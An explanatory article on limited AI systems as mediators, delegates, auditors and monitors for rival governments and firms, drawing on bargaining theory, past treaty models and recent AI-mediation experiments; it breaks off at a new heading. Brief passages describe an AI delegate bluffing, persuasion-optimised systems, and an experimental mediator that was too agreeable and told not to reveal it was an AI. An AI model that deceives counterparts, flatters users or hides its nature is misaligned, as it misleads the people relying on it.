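# Limited AI systems as aids to coordination and competition among governments and firms

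## What is a limited AI coordination aid, and what problem would it solve?

A limited AI coordination aid is an AI system that does one stated task, under restrictions the parties know in advance, to help rivals reach or keep an agreement. The rivals may be governments disputing territory or weapons, or firms disputing a contract or a patent. Proposals for such aids start from a puzzle in the study of bargaining, which is why rivals often end up in a war, a lawsuit or a stalemate even though some available deal would have left both better off. People who work on these aids hope that AI can help rivals reach more of those deals without giving a machine broad authority over anyone's affairs.

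### Confining a system to a task

Five settings define a limited AI system: its task, its inputs (the material it receives), its outputs (the messages that may leave it), its memory (what it keeps when the job ends) and its powers (what it can do in the world, such as moving money). Suppose two governments have agreed on a ceiling for the output of a chemical plant. They could load the plant's records onto an isolated machine, run a language model there, let it return only "within the ceiling", "over the ceiling" or "records insufficient", and then erase everything. The same model might write software or summarise novels elsewhere, because the limits come from the machine and the procedures around it, not from the model itself. How well those limits hold depends on how well people build and guard the machine and procedures.

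The idea that a very capable system can do a bounded job owes much to Drexler's (2019) *Reframing Superintelligence*, a report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Drexler proposed describing advanced AI by the services it provides, without assuming that it must resemble a mind with its own goals. His main example is a translation system, which takes in text, returns a translation, and is then finished. The system might translate better if it drew on deep knowledge of history, psychology and chemistry, but it would use that knowledge only to translate. Drexler also argues that developers can restrict a system from outside, even when nobody understands how it works inside, by controlling its computing resources, its communication channels and whether it can change.

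Translation is an easy case for this argument about design. A system that proposes peace terms has a less clearly bounded job, since persuading people to accept the terms is closely related to proposing them. Drexler answers that developers can optimise advice for quality without optimising it to win acceptance. He concedes that competition may still favour systems whose messages appeal to people for the wrong reasons.

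### Four roles

The aids differ in whom they serve and in what they may decide.

| Role | Whom it serves | What it receives | What it may decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI mediator | All parties to a negotiation | Each party's private account of its aims and limits | Which terms to propose |
| AI delegate | One party | That party's instructions and preferences | Which offers to make, within limits its principal sets |
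| AI auditor | The party under examination and the party that wants assurance | One party's confidential records | The answers to questions that both parties agreed in advance |
| Monitoring system | All parties to an existing agreement | A continuing stream of evidence, such as images or sensor readings | Whether to report a possible breach |

A single negotiation could use several of these aids. *Sketches of some defense-favoured coordination tech*, a 2026 design essay from the research organisation Forethought, describes an AI delegate that first asks the party it represents what matters most. It then negotiates with the other side's delegate through a neutral mediator and returns with a proposal and an account of the trade-offs. The essay also describes an AI auditor that two organisations hire jointly. The auditor goes through all of one organisation's data, asks for anything that seems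 to be missing, and reports its conclusions to both, along with how good its access was and whether anyone tried to mislead it. The operators then delete the data.

None of these four can impose terms on anyone. Forethought also sketches an AI adjudicator that could, by releasing money from escrow or charging penalties after a dispute. It would have much more power than the other four, and would depend on courts or a self-enforcing contract to carry out its rulings.

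### Why rivals miss deals that both would prefer

The standard account of missed deals comes from the political scientist James Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995). War harms both sides, so rational states should look for a settlement that gives each side what it could expect from fighting, without the losses. Fearon asked what stops them from reaching one.

For example, two states, A and B, might dispute a prize worth 100. A would win a war with probability 0.6, and war would cost each side 10. A can therefore expect 0.6 × 100 − 10 = 50 from fighting, and B can expect 0.4 × 100 − 10 = 30. Both would do better with any settlement that gives A between 50 and 70, since that leaves B with more than 30. In Fearon's notation, with the prize scaled to 1, the bargaining range runs from *p* − *c*<sub>A</sub> to *p* + *c*<sub>B</sub>, where *p* is A's chance of winning and the *c* terms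 are the costs of war. The width of the range is the sum of these costs, so a more destructive war leaves more room for a deal.

Fearon's result assumes that the states can divide the prize finely and that their leaders do not enjoy gambling. Even then the states may fight, and he names three possible obstacles to agreement.

**Private information, with reasons to misrepresent it.** Private information is what one party knows and the other cannot observe, such as the quality of its army or the losses it would tolerate. Suppose A puts its own chance of victory at 0.75 and B puts its own at 0.55. After subtracting war costs of 10 each, A expects 65 from war and B expects 45. These add up to 110, so no division of 100 can satisfy both. With these costs, the same is true whenever the two estimates sum to more than 1.2. Fearon gives the example of 1904, when Russia's leaders felt almost certain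 of beating Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff gave his own side an even chance if it attacked at once. The Japanese had better intelligence and knew how far their army had improved.

States can also agree about the odds of winning and still fight, because A may not know how much war would hurt B. Suppose the harm to B would be either 10 or 30. If A demands 70, B gives way in either case. If A demands 90, B gives way only if the harm would be 30. Otherwise B fights, which leaves A with 50. A does better on average by demanding 90 whenever it thinks the higher figure is more likely than not, so a rational A will then make that demand and risk war.

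B cannot simply tell A what its costs are, because a B with costs of 30 would gain by claiming costs of 10, so A learns nothing from the claim. In July 1914 Russian officials told Germany that they would not tolerate an attack on Serbia, but the German foreign secretary expected "some blustering in St. Petersburg". Mobilising troops is more convincing than talk, because a state that did not mean to fight would hesitate to do it, but it also makes war more likely. Fearon therefore argues that ignorance alone explains little, since the parties could cure it by talking if they had no incentive to mislead each other.

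**Commitment problems.** A deal can also fail because one party will later have reason to break it and nothing will stop it. With the original numbers, suppose that A is growing stronger and by next year would win with probability 0.9, that nearly all the prize's value lies in later years, and that a war now would settle the matter permanently. Next year A could expect 80 from fighting, so it would reopen any earlier bargain and leave B with 20 at most. B can expect 30 by fighting today. A lasting split of 60 to 40 would suit both states, but A cannot commit to keeping it, so B attacks even though neither side has hidden anything. *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell 2006) traces preventive wars, pre-emptive attacks and fights over strategic ground such as the Golan Heights to this mechanism, a large and rapid shift in power.

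**Indivisible stakes.** Some prizes seem impossible to divide, such as the Spanish throne in the dispute that led to the Franco-Prussian War. Fearon finds this the least convincing of his three obstacles, since states can pay each other, link one issue to another, take turns or draw lots. Powell goes further and treats indivisibility as a commitment problem. A lottery that gave A the whole prize with probability 0.6 would be worth 60 to A and 40 to B, which is better than war for both. But once the lots are drawn, the loser has nothing and would do better to fight.

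Scholars disagree about how much conflict results from poor information, and the answer affects how much AI could help. Powell thinks that informational accounts explain long wars badly, because after a few years of fighting each side usually knows the other well. He also thinks they are wrong about 1939. In his account, Britain grew more confident about what Hitler wanted after Germany occupied the rest of Czechoslovakia. This better information brought war closer, because Britain fought once it had learned that it faced an opponent it was unwilling to satisfy. Gartzke's *War Is in the Error Term* (1999) argues that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, and that explaining why a particular crisis ended in fighting is like explaining why a coin came up heads. If that is right, an aid can lower the risk of war, but it would be very hard to show that it had prevented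 a particular one.

Even rivals that have no secrets and can rely on each other's promises have to choose one deal from the range. In the example, a state that wants both sides to gain equally over war will propose 60–40, while a state that wants the shares to be as equal as possible will propose something like 51–49. Either deal is better for both than war, but they can still end up fighting if each has bound itself to refuse what it considers unfair. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict* makes this point about future AI systems that bargain with one another, and argues that no amount of bargaining skill guarantees that two parties will settle on the same rule. Human standards of fairness also vary. The article cites experiments by Henrich and colleagues in which one person offers another a share of a sum of money, and both get nothing if the other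 refuses. Average offers ranged from 42 to 48 per cent among Western students and from 25 to 57 per cent across fifteen small-scale societies.

Fearon notes that his analysis of private information parallels work on lawsuits, where the parties spend money on a trial that they could have saved by settling. The example fits two firms in a patent dispute if a trial replaces the war. Firms have a large advantage over states because a court can enforce their agreements. Commitment problems should therefore be less serious for firms, at least where a judge could detect the breach.

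### Which obstacles each aid addresses

An AI mediator would help most directly with private information and with the choice among acceptable deals. If A and B each told it their true limits in confidence, it could see that both would accept anything from 50 to 70 and propose 60 without revealing either limit. It could also search for side payments and linked issues that make an indivisible prize divisible. But B would still have a reason to exaggerate, and Forethought accepts that misreporting to a mediator will sometimes be advantageous. Fairness would also remain an issue, because somebody has to choose the rule by which the mediator picks 60 over 51, and that choice favours one side. A mediator would not address B's fear that A will be stronger next year.

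The main argument for an AI delegate is that it can work through many issues and combinations of terms faster than a human team, so it may find trades that tired negotiators would miss. It does not by itself remove any of Fearon's obstacles. A delegate may get good results for its principal by bluffing, in which case the incentive to misrepresent remains and the delegate acts on it faster than a human would.

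An AI auditor addresses the reason talk fails. In the example with uncertain costs, suppose an auditor could examine B's records and confirm to A that B's cost of war is 10. A would then demand 70 instead of 90, and B would accept. B would not have to hand over the records, which matters because evidence that proves a state's case can also show an enemy where to strike. Auditing has a narrower scope than this example suggests, because a cabinet's willingness to absorb losses leaves few records, unlike stockpiles and budgets. In Fearon's model, that willingness matters as much as military strength.

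Monitoring systems address commitment problems. If A knows that B will discover a breach early enough to respond, A has less reason to cheat, and B has less reason to strike first out of fear. This helps when the danger is a secret violation, but not in the preventive war described above, where A grows stronger openly without breaking any rule. Monitoring could help there only if the parties agreed to limit A's growth, for instance by capping its forces. Even with perfect monitoring, someone must be able and willing to act on a reported violation.

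### From bounded services to coordination technology

Drexler's services model limits the task, while a second line of work limits who learns what. In *Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency*, Trask, Bluemke and colleagues (2020) use the term "structured transparency" for arrangements that enforce a prior decision about who may know what, when they may know it, and what they may do with it. Two old examples are the secret ballot and the bomb-sniffing dog, which shows that a bag is safe without revealing anything else about its contents.

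The paper breaks the aim into five parts, and they translate easily into requirements for an AI auditor:

- **Input privacy:** whoever runs the auditor cannot read the records it examines.
- **Output privacy:** the other side cannot work backwards from the answer to the records.
- **Input verification:** the records are genuine.
- **Output verification:** the system carried out the agreed check and no other.
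- **Flow governance:** no party can change these rules alone.

Privacy and verification conflict, as Trask and colleagues acknowledge, because an answer is hard to trust without its context. The traditional remedy is a trusted third party, but that party then knows more than anyone else and must itself be monitored. Trask and colleagues hope that cryptography and related methods can reduce the need for such a party. They also list preventing war among the problems that better-controlled access to sensitive data might help solve, though their worked examples concern open research, energy management and credit scoring.

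In July 2024, Drexler's essay series *AI Prospects* discussed structured transparency as a matter of security and international cooperation. The most concrete proposals so far are in Forethought's *Design sketches for a more sensible world* (2026), which sorts possible tools into five groups: shared knowledge, personal decisions, strategic awareness, coordination, and assurance and privacy. Its essay on coordination draws on the last two groups and describes six technologies: fast facilitation of group decisions, automated negotiation, cheap arbitration, background networking that introduces people who should know each other, structured transparency for democratic oversight, and confidential monitoring and verification. Two more technologies support these six: AI delegates, and "charter tech", which analyses how an institution's rules will work in practice.

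Forethought ranks the six roughly by how achievable they are with present technology. Facilitation comes first and confidential monitoring last, which is discouraging for anyone concerned with rival states. Forethought says the security that high-stakes negotiation needs does not exist today, and it expects diplomacy to adopt such tools more slowly than business. It offers the six as sketches to encourage builders and suggests starting with low-stakes pilots.

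Forethought also warns that people can coordinate to do harm, and that confidential tools in particular could help them fix prices, run crime rings and even plot coups. A channel that lets two governments explore a settlement in private would also let two firms agree on prices at their customers' expense. Forethought still expects speeding up some versions to do more good than harm, partly because others will probably build the tools anyway and partly because the rest of society could use them to organise against abuse. It says it does not yet know which versions are best and has seen no convincing analysis from anyone else.

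## How have shared computer models helped treaty negotiators?

Treaty negotiators were using computer models decades before anyone proposed an AI mediator. In the late 1970s, delegates to a United Nations conference used a model of deep-sea mining to work out what mining companies should pay. In the early 1990s, European governments used a model of acid rain when they negotiated cuts in sulphur emissions. Governments with opposed interests used both models, and each model did a defined task with known inputs and outputs, although people wrote the equations by hand, so neither was an AI system in the modern sense.

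### Agreeing on the price of seabed mining

The Third UN Conference on the Law of the Sea brought together more than 150 countries. By 1977 they had settled many of the main questions in principle, but developing countries would not commit without a deal on mining the deep ocean floor. Parts of the Pacific floor hold nodules, small lumps of ore rich in nickel, copper and cobalt. Companies that mined them would have to pay a new international Seabed Authority, and a negotiating group under Ambassador Koh of Singapore had to decide how much.

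Lance Antrim, who helped to build the mining model, describes the negotiations in a chapter of Nyhart's *Coastal Zone and Continental Shelf Conflict Resolution* (1985). Developing countries expected large profits and wanted high payments, while industrialised countries expected thin margins and wanted low payments. Nobody had built such a mine, and outsiders could not check the industry's cost estimates.

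Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) had meanwhile made an independent estimate. It began as part of a graduate thesis on how regulation would affect companies' investment decisions, and the early calculations took more than a day by hand. The US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration then paid MIT to expand the model and put it on a computer. The team divided an imaginary mining operation into four parts: research and exploration, mining, sea transport, and metal processing. It estimated the cost of each part from company proposals, patents and the known prices of similar equipment in industries such as offshore oil. Users could change the assumptions about metal prices, the metal content of the nodules, taxes and the timing of the work.

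The program calculated a cash flow, *F*<sub>t</sub>, for each year *t* by subtracting investment, operating costs, US taxes and payments to the Authority from the mine's revenue. The main output was the internal rate of return, the rate *r* that solves Σ *F*<sub>t</sub>/(1 + *r*)<sup>t</sup> = 0. Roughly, a mine with an *r* of 12 per cent does as well for its investors as an account that pays 12 per cent interest. The program could also calculate the project's net present value, but this requires choosing a discount rate, and some observers feared that negotiators would treat the chosen rate as a fair profit.

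Developing countries had reason to be suspicious of this model. The US government had paid for it to help regulate American companies, and the US delegation used it first, after the economist James Sebenius saw that it could compare systems of taxation. When the Americans offered it to the whole conference in late 1978, the MIT team presented it at a workshop away from UN grounds, so that nobody would appear to have accepted it already. The Neptune Group, made up of church organisations that assisted the negotiations, sponsored the workshop. European mining representatives criticised the model, partly because they disliked having an independent source of information about their business. According to Antrim, this exchange helped convince leaders from developing countries that the model would not be biased against them. Ambassador Evensen of Norway, whom those countries respected, then asked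 the team to evaluate his own proposal and said he would use the results to revise it. The team also gave the conference a written account of its assumptions and tested proposals for any party that asked.

The team adapted the model to use the disagreement about profits. In an invented example, a good mine would earn 1,000 and a poor one 100. Developing countries put the chance of a good mine at 80 per cent, and industrialised countries put it at 20 per cent. A flat payment of 200 would ruin a poor mine. If a good mine instead pays 400 and a poor one pays 20, developing countries expect to receive 324 on average, while industrialised countries expect their companies to pay only 96. Both sides prefer this to the flat payment, although they still disagree about the odds. The two sides also differed over timing, since developing countries wanted a large total and industrialised countries wanted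 companies to keep more of their early income.

Later proposals moved in this direction. In 1979 the US delegation ran 14 scenarios and found that the draft terms burdened marginal mines more than very profitable ones. Koh's staff then tested many possible compromises on a smaller version of the model, which ran on an Apple II. Members of the US delegation maintained this version, but the delegation agreed that only Koh's group would see the results.

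Under the final terms, a mine would pay a royalty of 2 per cent of its revenue until it had recovered its investment with interest, and 4 per cent after that. It would also pay a share of its mining profits, and that share would rise with its rate of return. MIT tested the compromise on six scenarios. The mine's annual return after payments ranged from 6.1 per cent in the least profitable scenario to 23.9 per cent in the most profitable, and its total payments to the Authority over its life ranged from $258 million to $1,964 million.

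The talks went on for three more years, and nobody reopened these terms. When the United States later spent a year reviewing the draft treaty and listing the changes it wanted, the payments were not on the list. But the United States and other industrialised countries refused to join the finished Convention because of the dispute over seabed mining. The model had helped to settle only one part of that dispute, which was what mine operators should pay.

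### Deciding who should cut sulphur

European governments first agreed to cut sulphur without a shared computer model. In 1985, 21 countries signed a protocol to reduce their emissions, or the amount that crossed their borders, by at least 30 per cent by 1993. They all complied, but critics objected that the cuts meant little for the environment. Winds carry sulphur from one country to another, and some soils and lakes tolerate far less of it than others, so the same percentage cut can do much more good in one country than in another.

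The RAINS model, from the International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis (IIASA) in Austria, connects three kinds of information to deal with this problem:

- **Emissions:** The model estimates each country's pollution from its energy use, along with the cost of reducing it. UNECE (1998), a United Nations document from the preparations for a later protocol, describes a version that used national energy projections for 22 types of fuel in six economic sectors.
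- **Transport:** A table known as a source-receptor matrix gives the share of each country's emissions that lands in each place.
- **Ecosystem limits:** AirClim's *The Convention on Long-range Transboundary Air Pollution* defines a critical load as the highest yearly deposition that is unlikely to harm natural ecosystems in the long term.

A user can enter a plan for cutting emissions and see its costs and effects, or can set environmental goals and ask for the cheapest plan that meets them. The second method is an optimisation problem which, in simplified form, finds the emissions *e*<sub>i</sub> for each country *i* that minimise the total cost Σ *C*<sub>i</sub>(*e*<sub>i</sub>) while keeping Σ *s*<sub>ij</sub>*e*<sub>i</sub> ≤ *L*<sub>j</sub> at every place *j*. The term *s*<sub>ij</sub> is the share of country *i*'s emissions that lands at *j*, and *L*<sub>j</sub> is the limit there.

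Suppose a lake needs to receive 30 tonnes less sulphur a year. Half of country A's emissions land in the lake, and A can cut them for $1,000 a tonne. Only a tenth of country B's emissions land there, but B can cut them for $500 a tonne. Keeping one tonne out of the lake therefore costs $2,000 through A and $5,000 through B, so the cheapest plan is for A to cut 60 tonnes and B to cut nothing. A's government may well ask why it should pay for all of this, and the model doesn't determine how the countries should share the cost.

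Negotiators used this optimisation method extensively in the talks that led to a second sulphur protocol in 1994, according to IIASA's *From RAINS to GAINS and international legislation*. The new protocol based its targets on critical loads instead of a flat percentage. This gave governments grounds for asking some countries to cut more than others, but the calculated cuts were not binding, and each government still had to agree to its own target. Politicians also decided how much protection to aim for. Suutari, Amann and colleagues describe models of this kind as a way to calculate the reductions needed to meet "politically established targets" in *From Economic Activities to Critical Load Exceedances in Europe*.

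IIASA's *The RAINS Model* claims that governments could not have negotiated a later agreement on several pollutants without such a model. IIASA built RAINS, so it is not a neutral judge. *Use of the RAINS model in acid rain negotiations in Europe* notes that governments had reached earlier environmental agreements without a model, including the first step on acid rain in 1985. The evidence better supports the narrower claim that RAINS helped governments replace a crude uniform target with one tied to environmental damage.

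### Why a shared model can move both sides

Both models gave rivals a common set of facts, which can correct the mutual over-optimism that Fearon described. A former US negotiator whom Antrim quotes thought that a "mutual reeducation program" had broken the deadlock over the seabed. In his view, the MIT study showed that some economic fears in developed countries were exaggerated, and that some of the developing countries' demands would not have produced a healthy industry.

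The delegates could use the mining model without agreeing on a forecast. Anyone who doubted an assumed metal price could enter another one and see how much the rate of return changed. They could also see what a proposal would cost one side and bring the other. Sebenius's *The computer as mediator* (1982), which examines four negotiations that used models, adds that a delegation can leave an entrenched position because the analysis has convinced it, without appearing to concede to its opponents.

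Shared models work best when negotiators are uncertain about the world rather than about each other's intentions. Engineers could estimate the cost of a mine, but the MIT program had no information about the lowest payment developing countries would privately have accepted. The delegates also had to come up with compromises themselves, whereas an AI mediator would propose terms. Sebenius warns that models may be irrelevant where the parties' basic values or ideologies clash.

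Some delegates resented the model-building. Paul Engo of Cameroon, who chaired the conference's committee on the seabed, complained in 1978 that delegates had become "mere spectators" at an inconclusive contest between experts working from fictitious data. Antrim agrees that the parties' representatives must still choose the compromise.

The mining model's influence is hard to separate from that of the people involved. Koh had taught his group a lot about the economics of mining before the model reached the conference, and Evensen's reputation helped win its acceptance. Antrim admits that chance also played a part, since several other economic models were available. He and Sebenius took part in the events they describe, and nobody can rerun the negotiation without the model. Still, Koh's staff used the model to test the terms the conference accepted, which is more direct evidence of influence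 than exists for any of the newer tools below.

### Predicting how governments will behave

Newer decision aids are often built to predict what governments will do. *Diplomacy and Artificial Intelligence* (2022), from the German Institute for International and Security Affairs (SWP), tested two of them on past negotiations.

The first trial concerned a customs union that Germany and Austria began to discuss in late 1929. They kept the plan secret until a newspaper revealed it in March 1931. France and Czechoslovakia objected, Austria's banks ran into trouble, and France made its financial help conditional on Austria giving up the plan. Germany and Austria abandoned it that September. SWP asked the German company Aleph Alpha to give its language model a summary of one instruction to Germany's ambassador in Paris. The model produced five possible continuations. In one, absurdly, Germany wanted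 to exclude Austria from the union. Another contained a hint that Germany should bring in Czechoslovakia, which SWP found interesting because the idea had played little part in German strategy.

However, SWP also describes a paper from early 1931 in which a German official, Gerhard Köpke, suggested admitting both France and Czechoslovakia as equal partners. His government did not take up the suggestion, so it might have ignored the same idea from a machine. A modern language model may also have learned from histories of the affair, an advantage no adviser had in 1931. SWP accepts that a single example cannot support a general conclusion.

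SWP's other trial produced predictions that could be checked. Germany and its allies opposed resolutions on cybercrime that Russia put to the UN General Assembly in 2018 and 2019. SWP trained a program on earlier votes on recurring human rights resolutions and facts about each state, such as its type of government, then used it to predict which states would change their vote between 2018 and 2019. The program listed 37. SWP removed the United States, Canada and South Korea, which were obviously not going to switch, and compared the other 34 with the real vote.

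| | Changed its vote | Did not change |
|---|---|---|
| On SWP's list | 21 | 13 |
| Not on the list | 19 | 140 |

SWP's list of 34 states was about three times as good as chance, since 34 states picked at random would have included about seven of the 40 that changed. But the list missed almost half of the changes. SWP's forecast was right about 161 of the 193 states, and a forecast that no state would change would have been right about 153. SWP did not compare its program with experienced diplomats, and it accepts that a useful forecast would have to be at least as good as theirs. The program was meant to show Germany and its allies where to lobby, so it would have helped only one side.

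The German Foreign Office cooperated on the project, but the vote was over by then. As of January 2022, SWP had found no reliable sign that anyone was systematically using AI in diplomatic negotiations.

### A simulator for peace in Ukraine

The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, has built a public tool for drafting a settlement between Russia and Ukraine. The *Ukraine-Russia Peace Agreement Simulator* offers 20 provisions, including NATO membership for Ukraine, relief from Western sanctions and trials for war crimes. A user adds provisions to a draft and sees whether Ukraine, Russia, the United States and Europe would support them, oppose them or be willing to negotiate.

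CSIS's *Strategic Headwinds* explains that the parties' reactions come from a survey of policy specialists and people close to the negotiations. Respondents scored, from 0 to 10, how far each provision would satisfy each party and how flexible that party would be about it. CSIS used a statistical method to allow for differences between respondents, and set a minimum level of satisfaction below which each party would probably abandon the talks. An "optimise" button highlights provisions that might improve the draft.

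Like the MIT model, the simulator shows trade-offs, but its inputs are much harder to check. A sceptical delegate could compare MIT's figure for a ship with the market price, but nobody outside the Russian government can look up the worst deal Russia would accept, and the government has good reason to mislead anyone who asks. CSIS's description of its method includes no comparison of the scores with what the governments later accepted or refused.

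The same project includes an experiment with language models. CSIS's *Machine Learning Meets War Termination* (February 2025) describes a set of 333 peace agreements and 79 news articles about possible talks, while The Economist's *AI models could help negotiators secure peace deals* (2025) reports 374 agreements in the project's database. The software searched these documents for relevant passages, which a language model used to write its answers. The model picked out familiar issues such as territory and security guarantees.

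Its draft treaties were less convincing. The most ambitious one included a mutual defence pact between Ukraine and Russia. CSIS then asked for a version that suited Ukraine better, and got one in which Ukraine would stay non-aligned but could later join NATO. The researchers had to revise their prompts because early drafts treated territory inconsistently. CSIS concludes that such models can help with brainstorming if experts check the results. The experiment did not test whether the drafts help anyone to negotiate.

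No negotiator is publicly known to have relied on the CSIS simulator or on either of SWP's aids. CSIS analysts have used their own surveys and AI model for commentary, as in *What Could a Trump Peace Plan in Ukraine Look Like?* (October 2025). Other recent tools mostly serve people who aren't negotiators. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2024) describes Akord.ai, a chatbot trained on 1,500 documents about Sudan, whose makers want to help young people contribute to peacebuilding there. The Living Library reports that grassroots groups in Israel use data from a similar peace project to plan campaigns, and that its developers hope negotiators will eventually use it too.

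Governments may be doing more in private. WBHM's *Is AI the future of America's foreign policy?* reports that the Pentagon has funded the CSIS lab's work, that the US State and Defense Departments are experimenting with their own systems, and that Britain is considering AI for planning negotiation scenarios. Benjamin Jensen, the lab's director, told the broadcaster that the use of AI in foreign policy decisions was still in its infancy.

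## Can an AI mediator find deals that the parties miss?

The seabed mining model left delegates to think of compromises themselves. An AI mediator would take over some of that work. In experiments, software has come up with useful compromises for people in small disputes. There is much less evidence that it can outdo a skilled human mediator, or that it would work for people who negotiate on behalf of a government or a firm.

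### How a mediator looks for a trade

Suppose A and B disagree about two issues, X and Y, and each divides 100 points between the issues according to how much each one matters to it. A puts 70 on X and 30 on Y, while B puts 30 on X and 70 on Y. If they split both issues evenly, each gets 35 + 15 = 50 points. If A gets its way on X and B gets its way on Y, each gets 70. Negotiators call this kind of exchange logrolling.

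The parties can miss the better deal because neither has seen the other's numbers. If A assumes that B's priorities match its own, every gain for one side looks like a loss for the other, and halving everything seems fair. A mediator that knows both sets of numbers can find the exchange in four steps:

1. **Ask in private.** Each party tells the mediator its priorities without the other listening. Human mediators call these separate meetings caucuses.
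2. **Search for trades.** The mediator compares the possible deals and drops any deal that another one beats for both parties. Halving both issues goes out here, because 70 each is better than 50 each.
3. **Propose terms.** The mediator offers X to A and Y to B, and either party may refuse.
4. **Collect objections and revise.** A might reply that it could never defend a deal that gave it nothing on Y. The mediator could then offer A a tenth of Y, which changes the scores to 73 for A and 63 for B.

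The gain comes entirely from the difference in priorities. If both parties put 70 on X and 30 on Y, their scores add up to 100 however they divide the issues, so no deal the mediator proposes can raise the total. The example also assumes that both parties report their priorities truthfully.

Programs could do much of this before modern language models existed. *AutoMed* (Chalamish and Kraus, 2010) describes a program that needs only rankings from its users, because people find it hard to put exact numbers on what they want, especially when lives or prison terms are at stake. The program uses the rankings to estimate how each person would order every possible agreement, drops the inferior ones, and proposes a deal that ranks high for both. In an experiment with 82 people, every pair that used the program reached an agreement, and they finished faster than pairs without a mediator, some of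 which ran out of time or gave up.

Lin, Gev and Kraus (2011), in *Facilitating Better Negotiation Solutions using AniMed*, tested AniMed, a successor to AutoMed, on more than 100 people, who argued by video about a neighbour's rubbish and a shared basketball court. AniMed could propose a trade involving just two issues, which helped because people tended to settle their disputes piece by piece. Pairs that used it scored significantly higher, both individually and together, than pairs with AutoMed or no mediator. Yet people who negotiated without a mediator were content with their agreements. If rivals don't notice that they have missed a better deal, they have little reason to ask for help finding one.

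Both programs worked from a fixed list of issues and possible outcomes. A language model can work from ordinary conversation, so it could also suggest terms that nobody had listed.

### A dispute over a basketball jersey

In *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes*, Hale and Gratch (2026) tested a language model in this role against human mediators. They recruited 164 people in the United States to play an online seller whose customer had bought a basketball jersey for a sick nephew. The customer claims that the wrong jersey arrived, the seller thinks the customer misread the listing, and each has posted a bad review of the other. The two have to settle the refund, the reviews and any apologies. After eight messages, either can propose a final deal or walk away.

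OpenAI's GPT-4o played every buyer. Fifty-five sellers had an AI mediator, 50 had a human mediator and 59 had none. The human mediators were crowdworkers without professional training, who could earn a bonus for agreements that captured more of the possible joint gains. The AI mediator used a small model to read each message and rate the need to intervene from 1 to 10. If the score was above 7, a larger model wrote to the parties.

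Before the dispute, each seller divided 100 points among the issues. On average they put 39 on refusing a refund and 30 on getting the buyer's review taken down. The buyer always had 57 points on the refund and only 14 on keeping its review up, so there was often room for a trade. Both kinds of mediator could see these numbers, so the experiment skipped the first step of the procedure, which is finding out what each side wants.

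| | AI mediator | Human mediator | No mediator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disputes | 55 | 50 | 59 |
| Ended in a walk-away | 26 (47.3%) | 29 (58.0%) | 32 (54.2%) |
| Average interventions per dispute | 7.1 | 6.2 | – |
| Share of opportunities used to suggest a trade-off | 0.38 | 0.07 | – |

Fewer sellers and buyers walked away from negotiations when an AI mediated, but the differences between the three groups could easily be due to chance (*p* = 0.53).

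The effect on emotion was clearer. Hale and Gratch used another language model to score each message. After an AI mediator intervened, the average score for anger, fear and sadness in the sellers' messages fell from 0.24 to 0.18, on a scale from 0 to 1. The score did not fall significantly after a human mediator's messages, or at the points in unmediated disputes where the AI mediator would have stepped in. Compassion and joy rose from 0.09 to 0.14 with the AI mediator, though the three groups did not differ significantly on this measure. These scores are rough. When people rated 50 of the messages, their ratings agreed moderately with the model's for anger (a correlation of 0.58) but hardly at all for fear (0.03).

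The evidence on joint gains is weaker. Hale and Gratch gave each party points for what it achieved, and zero if the dispute ended in a walk-away. They measured the difference between the parties' priorities as one minus the cosine similarity of their lists of points. This is 0 for identical priorities, 1 when each party cares only about things the other doesn't, and about 0.28 for A and B above. The more the priorities differed, the better parties with an AI mediator scored relative to those with a human one. This pattern was statistically significant for the sellers' points (*p* = 0.04) but not for the buyers' (*p* = 0.16), and it fell just short of significance for the two combined (*p* = 0.056).

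Even if the pattern is real, it could mean that an AI mediator helps people find better deals, or only that it helps more of them reach a deal, since negotiations that end without one count as zero. This analysis also left out the unmediated disputes, so it can't show that an AI mediator produces more joint gains than no mediator.

The AI mediators suggested far more trade-offs than the human mediators. A mediator could respond after each message from the buyer or seller. AI mediators used 38 per cent of these opportunities to suggest a trade-off, compared with 7 per cent for the human mediators. Their suggestions could also be more specific. One AI message proposed either an apology from the buyer in return for store credit and the removal of the seller's review, or a full refund if the buyer paid to return the jersey. One human mediator said only that both sides would have to compromise.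 Hale and Gratch think the trade-off suggestions may explain the higher scores, but they did not test this.

The sellers' priorities also shifted. When Hale and Gratch asked for them again after the dispute, the average correlation between the old and new rankings was only 0.58, where 1 would mean the same order. People may have learned what they wanted by arguing, or they may not have thought hard about the first list. In either case, a mediator that relies on the first list could propose a trade the parties no longer want, which is a good reason to collect objections before settling the terms.

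### Finding out what a party wants

Bergen and Kraus (2026), in *Automated Mediator for Human Negotiation*, studied private talks between the mediator and each party before a joint session, a step missing from the jersey experiment. Mediators often hold these talks, but many skip them for lack of time or money. Bergen and Kraus cite a survey of more than 1,000 mediators in which 34 per cent skipped substantive preparation of this kind in civil cases and 61 per cent in family cases.

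The system uses GPT-4o in four roles. One module talks to the party, a second estimates the party's priorities and mood, a third checks each message before it goes out, and a fourth writes a report for a human mediator. In the first study, 38 students each prepared for a dispute with two fictional roommates about chores, quiet hours and guests. Twenty talked to the system and 18 to a professional human mediator, for eight to ten minutes.

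The two groups reported being about equally well prepared. On a five-point scale, trust in the mediator rose from 2.80 to 3.47 with the system and from 3.09 to 3.73 with the professionals. Confidence in a good outcome for everyone rose by a similar amount in both groups. The system was instructed not to mention that it was an AI unless someone asked, so the trust scores may not apply to a mediator that discloses this at the start. The system also estimated people's preferences more accurately than the professionals, with a typical error of 0.61 compared with 0.95.

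But the system was too agreeable. About 37 per cent of its messages affirmed what the student had said, compared with 19 per cent for the professionals. Students who talked to the system rated the disputed issues as slightly more important than before (+0.20 on average), while those who talked to a professional rated them as less important (−0.36). This could make mediation harder, because people who care more about every issue have fewer they are willing to concede.

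In the second study, Bergen and Kraus told the system to affirm less, challenge vague answers and ask how realistic the student's hopes were. With 22 new students, affirming messages fell to 17 per cent, and confidence in negotiating still rose significantly. The rise in trust was no longer significant, although the sample was small. Bergen and Kraus do not report whether the new instructions stopped people from becoming more attached to their positions.

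Nobody in either study went on to negotiate. The system also talked to only one party, so it could not find a trade that depended on what the roommates wanted. Bergen and Kraus intend the system to interview all the parties separately and pass its reports to a human mediator, who would look for trades.

### The Habermas Machine

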